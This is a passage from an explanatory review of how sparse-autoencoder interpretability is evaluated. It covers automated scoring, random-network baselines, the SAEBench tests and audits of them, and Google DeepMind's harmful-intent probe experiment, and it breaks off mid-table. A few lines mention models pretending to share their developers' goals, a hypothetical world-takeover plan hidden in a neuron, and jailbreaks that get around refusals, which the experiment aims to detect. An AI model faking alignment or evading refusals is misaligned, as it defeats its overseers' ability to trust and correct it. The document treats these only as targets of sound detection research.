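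Another approach, from *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), describes latents in a structured language instead of free-form English. The descriptions were about as accurate as free-form ones, but shorter and more consistent. Both approaches improve the description without changing the latent.

### Silent latents, weak activations and causal effects

The ten texts include no case in which the latent should fire but doesn't. Feature absorption produces such cases, and random sampling is very unlikely to find them. Suppose a concept appears in one passage in 1,000 and its latent fails to fire on a third of these. Then only about one in 3,000 of the passages where the latent doesn't fire contains the concept. A test with 100 random non-activating passages has about a 3% chance of including at least one, so the latent can keep a near-perfect score while missing a third of its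 cases. If the test did include one, the scorer's wrong answer would count against the description, even though the latent caused the error.

Descriptions can also miss weak activations. In the table, neither description covers "We won't quit", on which the latent fires weakly. Paulo and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for weaker activations, especially when the explainer had seen only the passages with the strongest ones. Accuracy fell less with descriptions based on the whole range, but these were sometimes too broad to be informative. Researchers who test descriptions only on the strongest activations, as many have done, will miss this problem. It matters when a latent is used as a detector, because a detector that counts every activation would include the small ones, which Smith and colleagues consider often uninterpretable.

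The score also doesn't measure the latent's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron could be making the model capitalize the next word or counting sentences, and the same description would predict its activations equally well in either case.

A latent can have an obvious effect on the model's output and still score poorly. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5) because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. To catch such latents, they proposed *intervention scoring*. They change the latent's activation while the model writes, have an explainer describe the effect, and measure how much more predictable that description becomes to someone reading the altered text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did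 slightly better on this measure than latents with high ones.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons fired on all and only the texts that fit GPT-4's descriptions of them, and whether the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind described. A high score is therefore weak evidence that changing a latent will steer the model as its description suggests.

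### Averaging over latents

Researchers usually score a whole SAE by averaging the scores of a random sample of latents. This gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Smith and colleagues object that an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it fires on many tokens than if it rarely fires.

They illustrate this with a deliberately useless SAE. Most of its latents each fire on one particular pair of words, which makes them very easy to describe. The rest simply restate the activation vector in new coordinates, so they can reconstruct it without explaining anything. Suppose there are 15,500 word-pair latents, each with a score of 0.9, and 500 of the others, each with a score of 0.1. The plain average is

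(15,500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.1) / 16,000 = 0.875

But suppose that on a typical token, 250 of the dense latents fire and only one word-pair latent does. Someone who looks up the active latents for that token will find almost nothing they can interpret. Weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency gives

(250 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 251 ≈ 0.10

The denominator of the frequency-weighted average is the L0. An L0 of 251 would probably arouse suspicion anyway, but the weighted and plain averages can also diverge in an SAE that looks normal. For example, an SAE could have 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50. If ten latents fire on every token and score 0.1, while the others all fire at the same lower rate and score 0.8, the plain average is 0.80 and the weighted average is 0.66.

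Smith and colleagues used the weighted average to evaluate their penalty for latents that fire often. By that measure, the penalty left interpretability unchanged or improved it somewhat, because fewer uninterpretable latents fired often.

Frequency weighting also biases the score, toward common latents. A latent for a rare danger might fire on one token in a million and contribute almost nothing to the weighted score, even if it were the latent a safety researcher most wanted to understand. The weights also depend on the choice of text, since a latent that is common in chat may be rare in web pages. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

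### SAEs trained on random transformers

Neither average shows whether the latents reflect anything the language model has learned. One way to test this is to train SAEs on a network that hasn't learned anything, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions that differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and their other weights.

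| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | values before training | values before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | trained | random |
| Control | a new random vector at every occurrence of a token | trained |

Heap and colleagues made the re-randomized versions by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained TopK SAEs at several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens and 32 active latents per token. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. They measured AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

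The control scored near chance, as expected. The SAEs on random networks scored much closer to those on the trained model than to the control, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model their curves overlapped with the trained model's. Explained variance showed a broadly similar pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found when the score separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models got larger.

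Heap and colleagues checked whether their settings were responsible. Results were similar when they trained on a billion tokens, which they tried in three models, and when they varied the width and sparsity. They also trained very small SAEs with four active latents per token on the one-billion-parameter model. These reconstructed activations clearly worse than the normal SAEs but had about the same interpretability scores.

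The latents listed in the paper suggest why random networks score so well. In one random version, a latent fired on "small" and another on "tasks". A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, which is easy to describe even if it doesn't track meaning. For example, a latent in a random network fired on "Christian" both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about church leaders.

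Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens by calculating its entropy. The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation, and 3 bits if eight tokens account for equal shares. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents that responded to many tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise across layers, and latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor scores. Individual latents therefore showed a difference between trained and random networks that was not visible in the average score.

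They conclude only that a high average score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found learned features in a trained model. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find such features. They also allow that a random network performs a simple computation of its own, which an SAE may describe faithfully. The experiments cover one family of models, one explainer and 100 latents per SAE.

Language may also be an unusually easy case, because a single word already carries a meaning and most words are rare. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork isn't tied to a single token. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones.

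Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random network as a baseline. A separate control uses a randomly initialized SAE on a trained model. Intervention scoring has an advantage with this control, as Paulo and colleagues found that its results differed clearly between a trained SAE and a random one.

### A second look at GPT-2 XL's neurons

An automated score depends on the explainer and scorer models as well as on the unit being explained. Using the same latents throughout, Paulo and colleagues got higher scores with larger explainers and lower scores with smaller scorers. So when a unit scores poorly, either it has no clear meaning or the models failed to find its meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been too quick to attribute poor scores to the units.

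In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, with just over 1,000 reaching 0.8. Cammarata, who had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons at the time of the 2023 results, but now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

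Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the change to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron fired on "pr" and on apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they also contained "pr" words.

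The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether a short automatic description could predict a neuron's activations. The 70% is the share of neurons that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. The "iy" neuron could pass the second test and fail the first, because a scorer who knows only that it detects "iy" would predict no activation on "do it yourself". Better tools probably explain some of the rise, but these two figures aren't enough to tell how much. Sampling error is small, since a sample of 500 neurons estimates a 70% share to within about four percentage points.

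The essay gives an even higher figure for a different model, Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots. A pole is one side of a neuron, so positive and negative activations count separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay good work, warns on his blog, thezvi, against reading the two numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

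The essay also challenges SAEs, which are meant to untangle neurons that supposedly mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the main evidence for such mixing and can study a network's neurons directly. Still, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents got significantly higher automated scores than neurons, even when the comparison included only the most active neurons on each token. But those scores are based on short descriptions that a model wrote from examples, and if Cammarata is right, such descriptions are especially bad at capturing a neuron with many offshoots.

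Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

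Nanda's other reservation would apply even if the 70% were correct. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks, such as being part of a plan to take over the world. Even an accurate description of each neuron on its own would not reveal that role.

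## The SAEBench test suite and how far its scores can be trusted

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have a high absorption rate, and its latents can have accurate descriptions even if the network it was trained on has learned nothing. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which scores each SAE on eight tests instead of one or two. They argued that no single ideal metric exists, so researchers should measure several properties that matter to SAE users. SAEs with better scores on the usual proxies often did no better on the other tests. Two papers in 2026 examined the tests and found serious problems with some of them.

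### The eight tests

Three of the tests are loss recovered, the automated interpretability score, and an absorption rate that also counts partial absorption. The other five are meant to test whether an SAE represents separate concepts with separate latents.

For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues train k-sparse probes on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or a programming language from a piece of code. The main score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent.

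Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is male and every nurse is female. The classifier therefore picks up on gender as well as profession. The researchers then find the latents most associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are independent. If the SAE keeps gender in a few latents of its own, removing them should make the classifier rely on profession. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

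SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

Here A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy, A_ablated is its accuracy after the latents are removed, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 65%, 77% and 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, attorney and architect. They then zero the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for that class's probe minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points each, the score is 0.18.

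RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from work by Huang and others, tests whether latents can change one fact in a language model without disturbing related facts. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that had no effect would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part and pass the second.

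The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can be used to make a model forget dangerous biology. The researchers pick latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on ordinary ones, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE does well if the model's accuracy falls a lot on questions about dangerous biology and hardly at all on unrelated subjects.

The whole suite takes less than two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card.

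### Results on more than 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, in three widths and at L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE.

The ranking by reconstruction did not match the rankings on other tests. Among the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at an L0 below 100, and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs. At typical L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported a 30 to 40% advantage on absorption and SCR. The old ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, but at an L0 above 200 it beat every other design on single-latent probes.

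Widening SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because a concept spread over many narrow latents is harder to remove by zeroing a few. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally did better on SCR as they got wider.

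The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and it did not appear on SCR with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. Sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range and did little to separate the designs.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tests. They kept these tests because they wanted a varied set.

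If the eight tests are sound, SAEBench shows that researchers spent much of 2024 improving a score that poorly predicts the qualities they wanted. But most of the tests are themselves proxies, so they can give misleading results for Matryoshka SAEs, just as reconstruction error can.

### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with a test on artificial data in which they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, and measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent.

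They did this once with all features equally common and once with frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 300,000.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies | Explained variance, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | about 71% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | about 71% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can fire at once, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

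When features occurred at different frequencies, all four designs explained about the same share of the variance, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. Explained variance therefore couldn't be used to tell which SAE had found more of the true features. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. SAEs may therefore miss a rare but dangerous concept, because leaving it out barely affects reconstruction.

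The setting is severe. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 features present at once produce a false reading of around 0.45 (0.1 × √20) on each absent feature. With more than 3,000 absent features, dozens will register as strongly as those present. Language models have thousands of dimensions, though they may also have far more features. The artificial features also occur independently, unlike real concepts, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder.

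TopK's advantage may also be limited to artificial data. On a real language model, TopK SAEs passed the paper's other check no more convincingly than the other designs.

### SAEs with frozen parts

That check compares normal SAEs with SAEs that have a handicap. Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of an SAE at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest as usual. If a test measures what an SAE has learned, a handicapped SAE should do much worse on it. They used three designs:

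- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents write are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to. Only the firing threshold and the decoder are trained.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

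The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 74,000 latents. In the paper's summary, the frozen SAEs scored lower than fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), and higher on RAVEL (0.73 vs. 0.72).

These figures use the best frozen design for each test. The table has the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

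| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen design came close on every metric. The frozen decoder did well on probing but badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

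This pattern makes sense given what each test uses. A probe reads only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its score of 0.69 doesn't show that a random SAE is good at probing. The frozen encoder, which scored 0.64, is the better control. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing raw activation coordinates, with no SAE at all. If the two set-ups are comparable, an SAE with a random encoder has no advantage over the raw activations, and a trained one has a modest one. Automated interpretability followed the same pattern. Only about 30% of latents with frozen encoders scored above 0.7, whereas the soft-frozen SAE averaged close to the fully trained one.

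RAVEL also depends on the decoder, because the edited latents must be turned back into an activation vector. With a completely frozen decoder, the score fell to 0.55, close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. Allowing its directions to move raised the score to 0.73.

The soft-frozen decoder can in fact learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. A direction of length 1 that just meets the limit has the form

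0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction of length 1)

since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. A latent can therefore turn towards a feature until their cosine similarity is about 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

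Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being able to point exactly along a given feature. They conclude that these SAEs must do well by making small adjustments to nearly random directions. But the calculation doesn't rule out latents that lean strongly towards a feature, which may be enough for RAVEL.

Under a stricter limit, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular part can be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but RAVEL only fell to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. So even a small learned component is enough for most of the RAVEL score.

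Ordinary SAEs may work similarly. In a normal training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training it had risen only to 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction by efficiently using the directions they started with.

The claim that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each test, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three random seeds per SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equally good, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance with only three seeds. For example, the trained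 SAE in the table beat the frozen decoder by 0.03 on probing, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds.

RAVEL could hardly have separated the SAEs in the other two layers. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52, so nearly all the edits were about as good as no edit. The model has probably moved the relevant facts to other tokens by those layers, as it does with spelling.

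Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing the gaps on each test. Their results most weaken the idea that a good interpretability or probing score shows that an SAE's decoder directions are meaningful, because an SAE can score well on both with directions that are random or close to it. This matters for steering, which adds those directions to a model's activations.

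### Repeating a test with a new random seed

In May 2026, Chanin audited the tests more directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He led the 2024 work on absorption and is a co-author of SAEBench, so he was partly checking his own work. He covered sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets that was added to the suite after SAEBench was published. He left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning test because it requires chat models.

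The simplest check was to run each test five times on one of the SAEs Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Any difference between runs must come from the test.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
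| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The minimum reliable difference is how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the gap isn't just noise from the test. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The usual multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.96, but Chanin estimated s from only five runs, which raises it to about 2.78. The result is

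2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

Suppose a researcher runs SCR once on each of two SAEs and gets 0.174 and 0.195. SCR's standard deviation is 0.008, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.008, or about 0.031. The gap between the two scores is only 0.021, so the researcher can't tell which SAE is better. On sae-probes, the same gap would be well above the minimum reliable difference of 0.008.

For TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score about 0.18 to be reliably better than one that scored 0.094. The 23% figure comes from a single SAE, but on three others, including SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, the variation was between 6% and 18%. TPP scores are also close to zero when few latents are removed, so even a small absolute change is a large percentage change.

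Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives a multiplier of about 2.3. (His paper states 1.6, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

Repeating a test on one SAE doesn't capture the variation between training runs. To measure that, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, with three seeds each. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the seed, and fluctuations between checkpoints during training.

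The version explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents. On SCR and TPP with ten latents, each seed had a different best version, although a random choice among four versions would produce this result 38% of the time for either metric.

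The tests' rankings were also less consistent with each other when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four very different SAEs that Chanin compared, but only 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Research on SAE designs mostly involves small differences like those between the Matryoshka SAEs, and a researcher who ran the suite once could easily attribute an improvement to a design change when it came from the random seed.

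### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should generally get better with training, so its scores on a good test should rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 27 points after the start of training. Most scores rose, including those for sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL.

As training continued, TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. TPP rose for all four when the test removed ten or fewer. But with ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. A researcher who relied on that SCR score would conclude that more training had made these two SAEs worse.

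That conclusion could be partly right, because longer training might cause more splitting or absorption, which would make a concept harder to remove with ten latents. With ten latents, SCR fell only for the BatchTopK SAEs, not for the Matryoshka SAEs, whose design discourages absorption. We therefore can't tell from the falling score alone whether SCR is faulty or the SAEs really got worse. To settle that, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality.

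### SynthSAEBench and the perfect SAE

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Its data are more realistic than those Korznikov and colleagues made. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its general one does, the condition that leads to absorption. A few features are common and most are rare.

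Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each had 4,096 latents, so he assumed each would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure an SAE's true quality, he paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents have the exact directions and activations of those 4,096 features.

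He then made artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect one particular feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". He included combinations because a human concept may cover several features. For example, "the letter L" might have one feature for the capital and another for lower case. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't test them this way.

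The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true quality across the 35 trained SAEs. A negative value means the test tends to rank SAEs in reverse order of quality.

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
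| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting of ten latents, TPP had no relationship with quality. Chanin also ran it on rare features that the SAEs should not have learned, where a good test should show no correlation, and found a correlation of 0.42. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. They cautioned that the comparison might be unfair because probes are less accurate on the random network, but Chanin's results make it more likely that the problem is the test.

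The results for SCR are harder to interpret. With ten latents, its correlation of 0.65 is about as good as sparse probing's. But the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score lower.

One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. In the perfect SAE, one or two latents contain the whole unwanted concept, so removing ten deletes at least eight others, some of which the classifier may need. In a worse SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents, ten would be about the right number to remove. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of removed latents rises.

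Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, but the case against TPP is stronger. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported SCR with 20 latents, and the correlation at that setting was still positive in a smaller version of Chanin's experiment. Across three variations of the synthetic data, the correlation for SCR with ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He thinks this range is too wide to be due to chance, but each variation had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are very imprecise.

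SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best. Their lead on SCR is probably not due to noise. At 20 latents, the minimum reliable difference for a single run is about 12% of the score, and Karvonen and colleagues reported an advantage of 30 to 40%. But even a real lead on SCR may not mean that the SAEs are better. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs now comes mainly from absorption, which they were designed to reduce, and from sparse probing and RAVEL.

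Matryoshka SAEs do less well on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka scored lowest at 0.31, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. At an L0 of 100 it was again lowest, at 0.38 compared with 0.83 for TopK. Matryoshka SAEs may keep a few familiar concepts in cleaner latents but recover fewer features overall.

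### What sparse probing doesn't measure

Sparse probing did best in the audit, especially the sae-probes version. Repeated runs of sae-probes gave almost the same score, the score rose during training, and it separated the four very different SAEs better than any other test except basic measures such as reconstruction error. Chanin attributes this to its larger set of tasks and more careful probe training. On synthetic data, sparse probing also tracked true quality reasonably well.

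Sparse probing accuracy does not reliably distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. When probes for single synthetic features could use up to 16 latents, nearly all trained SAEs scored above 99%, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A more basic weakness is that it ignores the decoder. Chanin took a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent wrote another latent's direction. He also made a version with random weights and the same L0. The table shows their scores on a reduced version of the suite.

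| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

The SAE with a shuffled decoder would be useless for reconstruction or steering, but its probing and interpretability scores didn't change. This supports the explanation for why Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders did so well on probing. SCR and TPP, which Chanin wants researchers to drop, both detected the fault. RAVEL also detected it, which makes RAVEL a useful complement to probing.

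The random SAE did clearly worse than the original on every test, including sparse probing. The frozen SAEs had scored closer to trained ones because much of each frozen SAE was trained. Still, a reader who didn't know what a random SAE scores could mistake 0.744 for the score of a mediocre SAE.

Chanin acknowledges the audit's limits. He tested how scores change during training on only one language model, and the four very different SAEs had one training run each. The comparison with known features uses one kind of artificial data and assumes that SAEs learn the most common features first. It also uses a synthetic form of sparse probing instead of the 113 real datasets in sae-probes. A test that passes all his checks could still give wrong results for real language models.

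## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and its decision to deprioritise

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Over the following months, it designed the JumpReLU SAE and released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Gemma Scope took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3. In March 2025, the team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research, partly because SAEs had performed worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in an experiment.

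### From scores to a practical task

By then, Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs find a model's true concepts, or that such concepts exist. Latents had far more structure than chance would produce, but anyone who typed a sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, would see some that didn't quite fit any clear description.

The usual scores couldn't show whether SAEs were good enough to be useful. Nanda points out that nobody knows whether preventing deception would take an SAE that preserves 90% of a model's performance or 99%. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve such scores.

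The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, they should already make something new possible. Even if an SAE only came close to a well-built baseline, the team would take that as a sign that SAEs were worth refining, provided it worked in a clearly different way. If it failed, researchers could still use the test to measure later SAEs.

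The task had to have an objective score, matter to other people, and give SAEs a plausible advantage. The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, which differ in kind from the training data. People who want a model's help with something harmful often use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals. Nanda considers a detector "basically useless" if it recognises only the jailbreaks in its training data. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a prompt still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

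### Why a few latents might generalise better

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. Noise is specific to the training examples and doesn't help with new examples, even from the same distribution. A spurious correlation holds across that distribution but not outside it. The true signal holds both inside and outside it. With enough data, a probe learns to ignore noise, so its out-of-distribution performance depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations.

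Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data involves role-play, and no harmless prompt does. Role-play then predicts the label as well as harmful intent does, and a dense probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would give the two equal weight. The table compares this probe with one that uses only a latent for harmful intent.

| Prompt | Harmful intent | Role-play | Dense probe's score | One-latent probe's score |
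|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, harmful | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Training, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New, harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dense probe gives both new prompts the same score, so it can't tell them apart. The one-latent probe can.

The team expected something similar from real SAEs. It assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A probe limited to a few latents would have to use the most important ones, while a dense probe could also pick up many subtle cues that happened to fit the training data. The team didn't expect SAEs to outperform the dense probe on prompts like those in the training data, because the dense probe learns directly from the labels.

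### The prompts and the SAEs

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a nine-billion-parameter model. The team took activations from layer 20, where probing was most reliable. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
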